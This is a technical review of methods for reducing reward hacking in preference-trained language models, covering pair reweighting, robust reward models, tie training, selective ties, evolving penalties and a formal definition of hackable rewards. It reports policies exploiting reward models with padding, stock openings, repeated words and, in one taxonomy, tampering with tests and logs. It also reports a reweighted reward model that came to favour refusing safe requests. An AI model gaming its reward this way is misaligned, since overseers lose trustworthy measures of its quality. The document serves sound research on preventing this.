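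Susceptibilities are closely related to these scores. If the loss were a parabola in a single parameter, the covariance formula would give exactly the influence function. Large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat, so $H$ has no inverse, but the covariance still exists. The pull towards $w^*$ also matters. On the parabola approximation, it adds $\gamma/n\beta$ to the curvature in every direction, which is about 167 at Wang and colleagues' settings ($n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$). Fein and Aranguiz-Dias added 0.01 to make their matrix invertible. Wherever the loss curves much less than 167, the susceptibility reduces to a comparison of gradients. A parabola describes a large network poorly, so the sampled susceptibilities may well contain more information than this, but it would be worth comparing them directly with the gradient score, which takes little compute.

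### From a target to one weight per pair

Patterning differs from these filters mainly in its next step, which computes the pairs' weights from a desired change in the benchmark losses. It collects the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$ with one row per benchmark loss and one column per pair. Giving each pair $j$ the weight $1+\alpha s_j$ changes the benchmark losses, to first order, by $\alpha\beta\,\chi s$. To find $s$, patterning must solve $\chi s = d\mu$, where the target $d\mu$ lists the desired change in each loss.

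The table shows an invented example with three pairs and two losses. The target is to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1.

| Pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | $s$ | Weight, $\alpha=1.5$ | Weight, $\alpha=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer beat a short one | −2 | +1 | −1/3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Short answer beat a padded one | +1 | −2 | +1/3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Equally long answers | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

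The changes must satisfy $-2s_1+s_2+s_3=1$ and $s_1-2s_2+s_3=-1$, and sum to zero so that the total weight stays at 3. Subtracting the last condition from each of the others gives $s_1=-1/3$ and $s_2=1/3$. The third pair keeps its weight ($s_3=0$) because changing it would move both losses the same way, while the target moves them in opposite directions.

With 74,508 pairs and three losses, countless solutions exist. Patterning takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is

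$$s_j = \chi_j^{\top}\,(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}\,d\mu.$$

Here $\chi_j$ is the column for pair $j$. In the example, the formula gives each pair one ninth of its Easy susceptibility minus its Hard susceptibility.

Some targets have no solution. If every pair moved the Easy and Hard losses together, no set of weights could move them apart. Targets that are only just reachable are also a problem, because the formula divides by how strongly the data can produce each combination of changes. If the true strength is 0.1 and the estimate is off by 0.05 in either direction, the multiplier is 20 or 6.7 instead of 10. Elliott and Murfet recommend a ridge term, which damps the weak combinations. Wang and colleagues did not use one and did not test whether it would change their results.

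Before this, Wang and Murfet had tried patterning only on small models. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they could speed up or delay the formation of a circuit that continues repeated sequences by changing the weights on individual tokens. They also trained small networks to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule required correct nesting, and the other required only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They used the susceptibilities to find strings that almost satisfied one of the rules, and changing how often those strings appeared changed the share of networks that learned each rule.

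### Debiasing Gemma 2 9B

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B Instruct on the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. They sampled 400 versions of it and used the losses on RM-Bench's three splits as the behaviours to change. Relying on style helps on Easy and hurts on Hard, so they aimed to raise the Easy loss by 2 and lower the Normal loss by 1 and the Hard loss by 2, with $\alpha = 250$. They chose these values after trying a range of others.

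The weights average 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5.3% are negative, which would cause the same runaway training as negative margins in RDO. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute value. They call this a heuristic, because it keeps the direction of the push but multiplies its strength by $e^m$, where $m$ is the current margin on the original label. If the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, the swapped label pushes about 20 times as hard as it should in theory.

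Retraining took a single pass through the data, so the weights had little time to fade. These are the accuracies over five training runs with different random seeds, including a second target with fifteen parts:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
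| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2) and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the overall score stayed about the same. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4 points. The target included a loss on Easy, but a model that had simply switched from rewarding style to rewarding substance would not have needed to lose so much. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model as it runs, raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points on a different model and lowered Easy accuracy by only 5.5. One Llama reward model trained on the large curated Skywork collection scores 86.5% on Hard, far above either method's result.

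The averages also hide large differences between the types of prompt. Each cell gives Easy accuracy followed by Hard accuracy.

| Prompts | No weights | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 29.4 | 70.9 / 31.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 35.2 | 71.5 / 44.1 |
| Harmful requests, to refuse | 99.1 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 97.7 |
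| Safe requests, to answer | 96.3 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 84.7 |

The three-part target worked as intended on chat, where the model now does equally well whether style helps or hurts, but it changed nothing on code.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues used the same RM-Bench prompts to define the target, guide the choice of $\alpha$ and measure the result. Computing the weights from half the prompts and testing on the other half would have separated these uses. The standard errors don't account for this problem, since the five runs share one set of weights and one set of test prompts. RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but Wang and colleagues also looked at it when choosing the targets, so it isn't a held-out test either.

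A milder setting from the same search may be a better trade-off. With a target of 4, −1 and −2 and $\alpha = 100$, Hard rose by 9.2 points, Easy fell by 6.8, and the RewardBench 2 score changed by less than its margin of error.

Patterning appears to do more than penalise length. The weights tend to be lower when the chosen response is longer, but the correlation is only −0.23, so a linear relation with length accounts for about 5% of their variation. Formatting has almost no effect on the weights when the two responses are similar in length.

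Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model with weights based on length alone. In a single run, its Easy accuracy dropped to 46.3%, its Hard accuracy overshot to 72.0%, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. These results are much worse than patterning's, but the comparison was uneven because the length weights were much steeper. They fell by about 2.5 for each standard deviation of extra length in the chosen response, roughly 19 times the slope found in the patterning weights. A chosen response needed to be only 0.4 standard deviations longer than average, relative to its rival, for the label to be swapped. Pairs more than one standard deviation from the average kept a weight of 1. The run shows that a crude length weighting can do serious damage, but Wang and colleagues concede that a milder one might have achieved a reasonable balance.

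### Why the model began to prefer refusals

The worst side effect was a drop in accuracy on safe requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is to answer rather than refuse. Easy accuracy on them fell 44.1 points, from 96.3% to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy fell 16.8 points.

Refusals are usually short, so a reward model that has learned to distrust length may start to prefer them. Wang and colleagues searched the training data for stock phrases of refusal and compared the average weights:

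| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 68,510 | 0.99 |
| Only the chosen response refuses | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected response refuses | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| Of those, chosen response over twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 |

The 2,112 pairs in the last row look just like the benchmark items the model had failed. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, so retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Nearly all came from WildGuard's harmless prompts with alarming wording.

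Length accounts for roughly 60% of the drop to 0.27, since other pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the drop is specific to refusals.

To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the rest unchanged and retrained with five seeds. The drop in accuracy on safe requests shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points on Easy and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal. The other results did not get worse, as Hard accuracy over the whole benchmark still rose by 14.6 points and RewardBench 2 still fell by 1.4. These pairs, under 3% of the data, had therefore caused about two thirds of the drop on safe requests.

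This is good evidence that developers can trace a failure back through the weights, which is harder with a method that alters the model's internal activations. The target also contributed to the failure. On safe requests, the Easy split mostly compares a long, correct answer with a short refusal, so targeting worse overall performance on Easy also means targeting higher scores for refusals.

### A separate target for each type of prompt

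The fifteen-part target avoids this by treating the three splits of each of the five prompt types as separate losses. Within each type, it raises the Easy loss, lowers the Hard loss by the same amount, and holds the Normal loss fixed. Wang and colleagues set the amount to 1.5 for chat, 2 for code and 1 for the rest, with $\alpha = 350$.

Easy accuracy on safe requests then fell by only 1.7 points, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7. But the gain in Hard accuracy shrank to 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3. Resetting the 2,112 weights by hand gave better results on both Hard (57.0%) and RewardBench 2 (76.0%), but Easy accuracy on safe requests was lower, at 83.0% compared with 94.6% for the finer target.

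The finer target also needs a much larger intervention, which swaps the labels of 18.1% of the pairs (about 13,500) and raises the standard deviation of the weights to 0.92. Some of this may be noise. Fifteen related losses are harder to move independently than three, so the formula relies more on weak combinations, which magnify errors in the susceptibilities. If so, many of the swapped labels were correct and had no real connection to the target, which would help explain the fall on RewardBench 2. A run with the ridge term could test this.

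The weights for whole datasets are easier to interpret. OffsetBias, which lost weight under DORM, gained weight under the fifteen-part target because its pairs tend to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. Magpie Ultra contrasts answers from an instruction-tuned model with the often garbled output of a base model. Its pairs lower most of the benchmark losses, but they lower the Easy loss more than the Hard loss, so patterning reduced their weight. Generally useful data can thus lose influence because they don't serve the requested change, and a narrow target makes this more likely.

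### Reusing the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and every new target requires another full training run. The method would be more practical if one set of weights worked for several models, so Wang and colleagues used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three more reward models. The table shows how each model's accuracy changed relative to its unweighted version.

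| Model | Hard, three-part | RewardBench 2, three-part | Hard, fifteen-part | RewardBench 2, fifteen-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

Within the Gemma family, almost all of the gains for the three-part target carried over to other models. The result for the 27B model is the most useful, because it suggests that developers could compute weights on a small model and apply them to a larger one. RewardBench 2 scores fell somewhat more than they did for the original model.

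On Llama, the gains on Hard were less than twice their standard errors, so they may be chance. The unweighted Llama model did have a bias to correct, since it scored 86.2% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard. With the fifteen-part target, Llama took the full loss on RewardBench 2 for almost no benefit. The weights must therefore reflect how Gemma learns from these pairs as well as what the pairs contain, although the Llama run also used a learning rate five times as high as the 9B run. Anyone moving to a new family of models should expect to need to compute a new set of susceptibilities.

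### A first-order method at full strength

The weight formula relies on a linear approximation that holds for small changes, but these changes are large. With $\beta$ at about 0.004, $\alpha\beta$ is about 1.0 for the three-part target, so the formula predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2. That is possible only if the average loss starts above 2, which is the loss on a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of about 1.9. Wang and colleagues accept that the formula supplies only the direction of the change and that the strength must be found by trial and error. The evidence that this direction still helps at full strength is experimental, and it did not help on code prompts.

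The sampled versions are also not guaranteed to follow the intended distribution. Sampling with a fixed step size leaves a bias that does not vanish, and the theory covers the estimates only in the limit of infinite data. The experiment estimates each susceptibility from 400 versions across four sampling runs, and successive versions within a run are unlikely to be fully independent.

Wang and colleagues trained no policy against any of the corrected reward models. They present reward hacking as a future application and suggest defining the target by the trained policy's behaviour instead of by benchmark losses. Their results show that reweighting can reduce a reward model's preference for long answers on fixed test pairs, but not that a policy would find the reward model harder to exploit. The model from the three-part target has almost the same overall benchmark score as before, but on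 safe requests it ranks a short refusal above a longer correct answer nearly half the time, so a policy trained against it could learn to refuse such requests.

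## Adding comparisons when the existing pairs cannot separate quality from surface features

Patterning and the other weighting methods change how much each comparison counts, but they cannot supply a comparison that the data lack. Suppose that every pair in a dataset sets a good, long answer against a poor, short one, and that people choose the good answer 73% of the time. The reward model has two parameters, a bonus $a$ for quality and a bonus $b$ for length, so the good answer leads by $a+b$ in every pair. With a weight $w_i$ on pair $i$, the loss is

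$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{good wins}} w_i\log\sigma(a+b) \;+ \sum_{\text{poor wins}} w_i\log\sigma(-a-b)\Big].$$

The fit depends only on the sum of the two bonuses. Equal weights give $a+b=1.0$, and other positive weights can change this total, but no choice of weights determines how it is split between $a$ and $b$. Rewarding only quality ($a=1$, $b=0$) therefore fits the data exactly as well as rewarding only length ($a=0$, $b=1$). Given a short, good answer and a long, poor one, the model that rewards quality scores the good answer 1 higher, while the model that rewards length scores the poor answer 1 higher.

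If the better response is always longer and always wins, a reward model that measures only length gets every label right, even when the differences in quality and length vary from pair to pair, as they do in real data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *RRM* for any surface property that is perfectly correlated with quality.

Reweighting can balance a dataset in which the shorter response rarely wins, but it leaves little usable information. If the shorter response wins in 2 pairs out of 100, each of those pairs needs a weight of 49 to balance the other 98. The weighted sample is then only as informative as about 8 equally weighted pairs. Adding suitable comparisons avoids this problem.

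### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The robust reward model (RRM) method creates extra comparisons from the existing data, without new human labels. Liu and colleagues start from a causal diagram in which a label can depend on how well each response answers its prompt and on "artifacts". Artifacts are properties of a response that don't depend on the prompt, such as its length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so a reward model can predict many labels from artifacts without using the prompt.

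RRM breaks this link by mixing examples. For each prompt, it takes the chosen and rejected responses and adds both responses from each of two other randomly selected examples. These six responses form 15 pairs, of which 14 are new:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses meets a borrowed one. The prompt's own response wins, even if it was the rejected response in the original pair.
- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed. These pairs are ties, with a target probability of 50%.

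A long answer borrowed from another prompt therefore loses to a short on-topic answer as often as a short borrowed answer loses to a long on-topic one. Most of the new pairs are too easy to help with training, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept the pairs where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

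They trained both reward models from Gemma 2 9B and used each to select a policy's responses or to train the policy. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and control for length.

| Reward model | Use | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | best of 8 | 36.9 | 3,072 |
| RRM | best of 8 | 47.7 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | best of 64 | 40.5 | 2,992 |
| RRM | best of 64 | 62.8 | 1,770 |
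| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5 | 2,416 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7 | 1,722 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5 | 1,723 |

Going from 8 samples to 64 added 15 points with RRM and fewer than 4 with the ordinary reward model, so the correction held up under stricter selection. But best-of-64 sampling is still mild optimization pressure, at about 3.2 nats. The ties contributed less than a point, so nearly all of the gain came from the pairs that compare a prompt's own response with one borrowed from another prompt.

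Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. When they later added the same phrase to some of the policy's samples, RRM selected those samples less often than the ordinary reward model did.

On the first RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. The rule for ties may also have contributed to the drop, because it treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. For example, it counts a correct calculation and a wrong one as equally good if both answer some other question.

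Borrowed responses also cannot expose a bias that depends on the prompt, such as flattery. Whether a response agrees with the user depends on what that user wrote. Flattery and quality remain as correlated as before within the original pairs.

### How DPO learns a spurious feature

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses to the same prompt. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive it from an analysis of how DPO picks up spurious features. They describe each response by a list of features, some of which determine its quality while the rest are spurious. The policy's log-probabilities are linear in these features, which turns DPO into logistic regression on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Let $\mu$ be the average of these differences and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their average products. When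 margins are small, training settles at weights $\theta$ (measured from the reference model) that satisfy

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

A spurious feature can gain weight because the chosen responses have more of it on average (a mean bias), or because it is correlated with a feature that matters and takes on some of that feature's weight.

For example, say one feature measures quality and another measures length, where each has an average square of 1 and their product averages 0.5. If the chosen response scores 0.2 higher on each feature on average, and $\beta=1$, both features get a weight of 0.27. More data from the same source would not change these weights.

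Moya and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature generically gets some weight if either condition holds. But the two effects can cancel. With small margins, they do so when people choose by quality alone, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the model's features capture quality exactly. In this example, the average lead in length is then 0.1 and the weight on length is zero. The model still relies on length when its features capture quality imperfectly, because length then helps to predict which response is better. Language models are probably usually in this second situation, but the cancellation makes the problem less universal than the theorem suggests.

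### Why ties reduce the reliance

A tie pairs two responses of equal quality that differ in a spurious feature, and a coin flip decides which one to label as chosen. Quality cancels in the margin, so any remaining margin comes from the spurious feature. At a margin of 1, a label that agrees with the margin widens it with strength 0.27, and one that disagrees narrows it with strength 0.73. On average, the ties therefore shrink the margin until it reaches zero.

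In the example with quality and length, suppose that 30% of the training data are ties whose differences in length are as large as those in the ordinary pairs. The weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.17, and the weight on quality rises from 0.27 to 0.32. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the data are ordinary pairs, and the spurious differences have an average square of $\lambda_0$ in those pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties, the spurious weights shrink at least to the fraction

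$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their original size. This bound needs a further condition, which is that adding ties does not strengthen the remaining pull towards the spurious features.

The random labels must stay balanced. Half of them contradict the model's current margin, so a method that discounts contradicted labels, such as Reliability-Weighted DPO, could cancel much of the benefit.

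Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a small neural network and then on Llama 3.2 1B. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25%, whether it had trained on 2,000 or 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% in the larger runs.

The Llama model had to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined quality, while seven other details, such as street number and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data.

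| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, little spurious contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% ties, large spurious contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so the ten-point difference in the last column comes from which ties they contained. In a separate sweep, making ties a tenth of the training data was enough to raise accuracy on the reversed test by 11 points. It is puzzling that the model trained with high-contrast ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, because a model that ignored the seven details should do equally well in both cases.

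Real data would need another source of ties. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) propose letting annotators mark two responses as equally good. Their impression is that some companies already collect such judgements but leave the tied pairs out of training. They also propose asking a model to rewrite a response in many ways without changing its quality, and asking annotators to check the results.

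A known bias can be corrected by adding pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. These pairs correct the bias faster than ties do, but someone has to identify the feature first, and too many such pairs can make the model averse to it. Ties, in which both responses are equally good, have no effect once the spurious margin reaches zero, and they can reduce the weight on any feature that differs between the tied responses, including features nobody has noticed.

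Both approaches rely on someone's judgement of quality. In a comment on the post, a reader described a case in which a careful judge makes some of the same mistakes as the hasty judge who labelled the training data. The authors agreed that ties chosen by the careful judge would reduce the hasty judge's errors but could not correct the errors they share.

### Choosing which ties to add

A tie that the model already scores as equal teaches it nothing, so a random sample of ties wastes some of the training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, look for the ties that most reduce the reliance. They measure reliance as $E$, the average square of the part of the margin that comes from spurious features. For a candidate tie $j$ with margin $m_j$ and spurious difference $d_j$, the predicted reduction in $E$ is

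$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\big\langle \nabla E,\; K^{-1}d_j\big\rangle.$$

The first factor that varies between ties, $\tanh(m_j/2)$, is the net strength of the push, which is $0.73-0.27=0.46$ at a margin of 1. The term in angle brackets measures whether the push lowers the reliance after the rest of the model has readjusted. In this term, $K$ describes how strongly the training loss resists each change. The term can have the opposite sign to the margin, so some ties increase the reliance. The rule selects the $k$ ties with the largest $A_j$. As with patterning's susceptibilities, the prediction is exact only for small changes to the data.

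Computing $K$ for a language model takes a lot of computation, so they also derive a simpler rule that selects the ties with the largest absolute margins. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs, the expected reduction from a tie with absolute margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. The expected reduction is therefore about 12 times as large for a tie with a margin of 2 as for one with a margin of 0.5.

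On language models, the rule that needs less computation did at least as well as the full calculation. In a new version of the hotel task, adding the 500 ties with the largest margins gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed test, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the safer of two responses was always correct, but in the training data it also usually contained more emojis. Accuracy there was 68.4% with the largest-margin ties and 59.3% with random ones.

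High accuracy on a reversed test could also mean that the model has learned the opposite bias. Moya and colleagues therefore added a test in which the spurious features carry no information. In their linear simulation, accuracy on this test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ties, so selection did reduce reliance on the spurious features. Using the whole pool of 500 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 86.0% to 84.2%, as expected when a model stops using a feature that predicts well there.

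All these experiments used ties made by changing features already known to be spurious, so the tied responses were certain to be equal in quality. In natural data, a large margin between tied responses could also mean that the annotator overlooked a real difference. The rule that favours ties with large margins would then favour mistaken ties, and their random labels would train the model to ignore differences in quality that it had correctly detected.

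### Penalties written during training

None of these studies trained a policy with long reinforcement learning against the corrected reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did so in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, after adding pairs that targeted exploits they had already observed. They found the exploits with Dynalize, which subtracts penalties from the reward model's score without changing the model.

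Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits among the responses that the reward model favours and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list. If $h_j$ is 1 when a response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y).$$

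A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They tracked true quality in counselling with MindEval, in which a language model rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6, and in creative writing with a benchmark scored out of 100.

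| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone led to over-optimisation in both tasks. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize prevented most of the decline, and two other judge models confirmed its lead in counselling. On MindEval, it gained most on the scale where repetitive and formulaic replies score low. The penalties target similar flaws, but Dynalize also led on the other four scales.

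Penalties can target only habits that have already appeared. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty covered that opening. Checking every response also adds to the cost of training.

### Retraining on the discovered exploits

Dynalize produced a list of 20 exploits in counselling and many responses that showed them. Baldo and colleagues used these to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original set of roughly 30,000. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original model.

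A new policy trained against this reward model behaved as before, with its MindEval score rising at first and then falling while its reward kept rising. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy is likely to find new exploits after each correction, and that penalties are more efficient because they do not require retraining the reward model or restarting the policy.

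They describe the exploits found with the new reward model as mostly different, but at least six of the 15 closely match entries on the first list. These include asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before a question, and offering a menu of answers. The new pairs therefore don't seem to have fully removed the biases they targeted. Other entries were new, such as ending a conversation with a one-word reply. Most of the original penalties concerned padding, so the new pairs may have suppressed one bias while strengthening another, an excessive preference for brevity. The list doesn't show how common each habit was, so we can't tell from it which kind of failure mattered more.

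One round of targeted data did not prevent reward hacking in the experiment, even though the new pairs made up a third of the enlarged dataset. This is weaker evidence that better data could not prevent it, partly because of how Baldo and colleagues chose the pairs. They required chosen responses to score highly under the original reward model, so those responses probably reflected any of its biases that were not yet on the list, and the new labels would then reinforce those biases. The rejected response also did not have to outscore the chosen one, so the original model may already have ranked many of the new pairs correctly.

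The result comes from one task and one round of retraining, and no comparison run added 15,000 ordinary pairs. Baldo and colleagues also don't report whether the decline began later or was smaller than with the original reward model. Either would mean the new pairs had helped. A stronger test would use only pairs in which the exploit had outscored a better reply, have psychologists label them, and repeat the process for several rounds.

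## What the methods share, where they differ and which kinds of reward hacking they reach

Researchers have tested most of the weighting methods under easier conditions than the long policy training that Baldo and colleagues used, as the last column of this table shows.

| Method | What sets the weight | Fixed or updated | Acts on | Error it targets | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
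| OCRM | how likely the current policy is to write the pair, relative to the starting model | updated each round | reward model | distribution shift | policy, quality measured after several rounds |
| WPO | how likely the current policy is to write the pair | updated each step | policy | distribution shift | policy, finished models |
| Importance-weighted DPO | the same ratio as OCRM, with a cap | updated each step | policy | distribution shift | policy, quality tracked during training |
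| RDO | reward margin | fixed | policy | slight preferences counting as much as strong ones | policy, finished models |
| Gap filter | size of the reward gap (keep or drop) | fixed | reward model or policy | unreliable labels on close pairs | policy, finished models |
| Margin Adaptive DPO | reward margin | fixed | policy | one penalty strength for close and clear pairs | policy, finished models |
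| POWER-DL | the policy's own prediction, which the label drifts towards | updated | policy | chance errors in thin data | policy, finished models and one run of three rounds |
| DORM | uncertainty and disagreement, then trusted ratings | updated | reward model | wrong labels | benchmark, and DPO on fixed responses |
| DynaCF | change in margin after edits to style | updated each step | reward model | spurious features | benchmarks only |
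| Reliability-Weighted DPO | how strongly the policy contradicts the label | updated | policy | wrong labels | policy, after one and two passes |
| Noise-corrected loss | current margin and an assumed share of wrong labels | updated each step | either | wrong labels | best of 20 responses |
| Patterning | estimated effect of the pair on benchmark losses | fixed | reward model | any bias that the benchmark exposes | benchmarks only |

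DPO and its variants always train a policy, so a trained policy is weak evidence about over-optimisation unless the study also tracked the policy's quality during training. DynaCF and patterning, the two methods aimed most directly at spurious features, lack even a trained policy as evidence.

All twelve methods reuse existing labels but differ in how they choose which to emphasise. OCRM, WPO and importance-weighted DPO weight them by how likely the responses are, regardless of which one was preferred. DORM, DynaCF and patterning use outside information, such as trusted ratings, editing rules or a benchmark. The other six use scores or predictions from a model usually trained on the same or similar labels. These six take little extra effort, but they are poorly suited to correcting a bias that the model has learned.

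### Which causes a pair weight can reach

Reweighting preference pairs can correct an error only if some labels in the dataset already favor the better response and something distinguishes those labels from the rest. How often both conditions hold depends on the cause of the reward hacking.

Random labelling mistakes usually meet these conditions, because most of the labels are right and many of the mistakes contradict the general pattern. Mistakes that consistently favour one feature often don't, because they become part of the pattern.

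When data is thin, some errors arise by chance. A method may be able to detect that only one comparison supports a response, but no other label shows whether that comparison was misleading. Giving it less weight therefore helps only if the model's default behaviour is better than what it would learn from that comparison.

Reweighting can address spurious features only if the data include enough pairs in which the worse answer has more of the feature, such as pairs where a short, good answer beats a long, poor one. It has a similar limit with distribution shift. In the earlier example with summaries, weighting could correct the length bonus only because the starting model had written some overlong summaries.

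Labels are hardest to correct when raters prefer the wrong thing, because the labels accurately record what the raters wanted. Suppose a flattering answer beats an honest one of otherwise equal quality in 70 comparisons out of 100. Giving the other 30 labels a weight of 7/3 would cancel the preference for flattery. But nothing in the data shows that it should be cancelled, and a method that discounts contradicted labels would strengthen it by giving those 30 less weight. The correction has to come from someone with different judgement, for example through a validation set.

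Finally, the reward may come from a faulty grader or test and not from a preference model. There are then no pairs to weight.

The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts reward hacking into four levels by what the policy exploits. At the first level, the policy exaggerates surface features such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. At the second, it finds shortcuts that look the same as honest work to the evaluator, such as a correct answer with made-up reasoning. At the third, it exploits the blind spots of a particular judge, and at the fourth, it interferes with the tests, logs or tools used to assess it. Most of the weighting methods address the first level. They could affect the second and third where the evaluator is a reward model trained on pairs that expose the problem, but not where it is a program that checks only the final answer, because then there are no preference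 pairs to reweight.

### How accurate a corrected reward would have to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when optimising a proxy is guaranteed never to make things worse. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $r$, and $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the proxy $\tilde r$. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

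$$J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\tilde r}(\pi) > J_{\tilde r}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If a policy is treated as a list of rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives the same score to some lists that differ in worth to the owner, but it never scores a worse list above a better one.

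This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic on half of all days earns an average of 0.5 a day under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

The main theorem extends this result to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Examples include the set of all stochastic policies, the set of policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

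For a language model answering a single prompt, the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, so moving a little probability from one response to another changes it in proportion to the gap between their rewards. If the gaps in the proxy reward are not proportional to the gaps in the true reward, some combination of small moves raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

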